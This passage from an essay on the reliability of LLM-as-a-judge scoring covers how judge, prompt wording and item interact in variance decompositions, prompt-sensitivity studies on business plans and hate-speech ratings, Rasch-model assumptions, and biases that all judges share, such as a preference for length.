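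The judges' average scores show only how much they differ in severity. To learn whether the terms also make the judges rank the replies more alike, the shop should estimate the item-by-judge variance with and without the terms. If the variance falls from 0.20 without them to 0.08 with them, the missing terms explain much of the disagreement about particular replies.

The shop could test several causes together by having four judges rate 100 replies under every combination of two wordings, the terms present or absent, and an employee or chatbot label. With three runs of each, that would take 9,600 requests and cost about $40 at the average price Sunkavalli paid for 110,571 requests.

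### Interactions in real ratings

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested wording this way, using four older open models, up to nine prompting strategies and texts in 27 languages. The judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the strategy explained 1.2%. The interaction between them explained 5.6%, so a strategy's effect on scores depended heavily on the judge.

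Translating the instructions into the language of the text being judged raised the average score Gemma gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya's by 0.32. On translations into African languages, the translated instructions gave Gemma its best agreement with human scores and Aya its worst. Part of this interaction between judge and prompt arises because Gemma gave far lower scores than the other judges with the plain English prompt, but similar scores with the other strategies. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts.

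The wording of instructions can have almost no average effect on scores and still make judges disagree. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges decide whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using several wordings of the instructions. The table shows how much selected sources contributed to the uncertainty in the average safety score.

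| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Prompt | under 0.5% |

The same rewording made some judges stricter relative to others, but the effects nearly canceled out in the average, so the last row alone would suggest that wording didn't matter. These shares describe the uncertainty of a benchmark's average, not of single scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the essay components. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the original cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight runs would raise the cost to 120 times the original and reduce the error by only about another 5%.

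Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that the choice of model was the largest source of variation. They crossed it with prompt detail and either the rating scale or the amount of reasoning. Their judges averaged 96.5% accuracy when checking answers to difficult questions, but made different kinds of mistakes. Switching models changed the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer by up to 56 percentage points.

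Sachdeva and Boudol varied the order of the survey questions. Putting the most extreme question first made most of the nine judges more severe, but the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to a more hateful answer fell by nearly half. The reversed prompt also omitted an example of dehumanizing language that was in the original, so order was not quite the only change.

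They then compared how the judges rated 5,990 comments about different groups of people. All nine judges called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than their usual severity predicted. For comments about Black people, the less capable judges did so more readily than predicted, and the more capable ones generally less readily. This split would make judges disagree, while the shared tendency on comments about Muslims would be hard to notice without human ratings.

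In Sunkavalli's study, rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the judges' order from most lenient to most severe (Kendall's tau = 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed it considerably (tau = 0.56, below the preregistered standard of 0.8). A judge that is lenient under one wording of a rubric may therefore not be lenient under another.

### A study of business plans

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, report that small design choices can shift labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. They had models choose between two descriptions of business models, A and B, usually 20 times under each condition. The table shows how much the models' tendency to choose A changed.

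| Change | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Asking which is better written instead of more likely to succeed | 13 |
| Answering as the founder instead of an investor | 16 |
| Answering as an environmental activist instead of an investor | 69 |
| Answering as an environmental activist instead of the founder | 85 |
| Restructuring the sentence, compared with other phrasings | 8–28 |
| Naming Elon Musk or Peter Thiel as a backer instead of an unknown person | 13 |
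| Using Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 |

Some of these shifts are not measurement errors. A model should answer differently when asked whether a text is well written than when asked whether a business will succeed. The activist role may also have led the model to apply a different standard, although it was still asked which business was more likely to succeed. The shifts from the rephrasings and the famous backers are better evidence of unwanted sensitivity, since neither should affect the answer. Replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

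The study can't show whether these changes make judges rank texts differently, because every comparison in the table used the same two descriptions. With one item, there is no item variance and no way to estimate an item-by-judge interaction. This also explains why kappa between six models averaged only 0.03. The models were repeating one decision, so their answers could match beyond chance only if their random variation coincided. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge that kappa is meant for distinct items.

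Another of their tests does show that the effect of format depends on the judge. Three models assessed the claim that A was better than B by answering a yes/no question, using a five-point scale, and giving a probability. GPT-4o Mini almost always answered "no" to the yes/no question but leaned toward "yes" in the other two formats. o4-mini was fairly consistent across all three. Whether these two models seem to agree about the same texts would therefore depend on the format.

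### When two prompts measure the same thing

Both methods treat reworded prompts as measuring the same thing. If a new wording adds a requirement, part of the prompt component reflects a change in what the scores measure. In a test of multiple-choice questions, Messing found that one of five prompts had left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Without that prompt, wording explained 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

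Researchers disagree about which changes to a judge's prompt are harmless. Kishore recommends varying the order of the score descriptions, the role given to the model and the output format. Messing requires the answer format to stay fixed. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, allow only typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and argue that reordering the rubric creates a new measuring instrument.

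The stricter rules make the prompts more likely to measure the same thing, but they can also hide a real problem, because two almost identical prompts will produce similar scores. Kishore's broader approach is closer to how much prompts vary in practice, but the large effect of roles on the business texts suggests that a role is rarely a neutral change. Kishore advises having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting any scores.

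### Other assumptions

Separating the three-way interaction from random variation requires repeated runs, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three. It also points out that adding items doesn't reduce the error from judges favoring different systems. If the shop compares two chatbots and one judge prefers the first one's style, scoring 10,000 replies instead of 100 won't remove that preference, but adding other judges can reduce its effect.

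Estimates based on only a few judges or prompts are imprecise. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in severity between three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.02 to 4.14. It is easy to write more prompts, but the number of suitable models is limited.

The standard Rasch model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that all questions distinguish equally well between high and low cases, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes. It gives every judge the same thresholds between scores. That would misrepresent a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, which used only two different scores on the 15 Thai bar exam answers. More general versions relax some of these assumptions.

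A judge's answers to different questions should also depend only on the terms in the equation. This assumption failed in Sunkavalli's study, where each judge scored all five competencies in one reply and a general impression of the essay influenced all five scores. Sunkavalli therefore checked the severity estimates against simple averages, which gave the same order. When six of the judges scored each competency in a separate request, this influence fell by about half.

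Severity may also vary with the quality of the text. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the essays people scored highest include some they overrated. In a check that avoided this problem, the pattern remained on two of the four sets of English essays, disappeared on one and reversed on the other. Where the pattern is real, subtracting a constant from a judge's scores can't correct it.

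### Errors that all the judges share

Without an outside standard, neither method can detect an error that all the judges share, because the shared error counts as part of the signal. Suppose 0.15 of the item variance of 0.50 in the shop's example came from all the models' shared preference for long replies, and length was unrelated to quality. The reliability of four models would still be 0.78, and it would approach 1 with enough models and prompts. But only 70% of the item variance would reflect quality, so even perfectly reliable scores would have a correlation of 0.84 with quality.

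Kishore built a bias of this kind into simulated data to show how easily researchers could miss it. The models' average score correlated at 0.88 with the human average and met the usual standards for automated scoring. The bias appeared only when Kishore subtracted the human scores from the models' scores and compared the difference with length, a check that requires having human scores and correctly guessing that length matters. For about every 9.5 additional words, the models' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores.

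An outside standard can't reveal errors the judges share if it depends on their verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges verified reference answers, but they treated the majority verdict on an item as correct when at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed. This rule determined the labels for 553 of the 600 items, and any mistake the majority made on them would have counted as correct.

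Sachdeva and Boudol could see that all nine language models were less severe than the median person only because human ratings had fixed the scale. When they fitted the Rasch model to the language models' answers alone, it still ranked the comments much as people did (rho = 0.92). But a tendency shared by all nine judges would have made every comment look more hateful without changing the differences between judges, so this fit could not have detected it.
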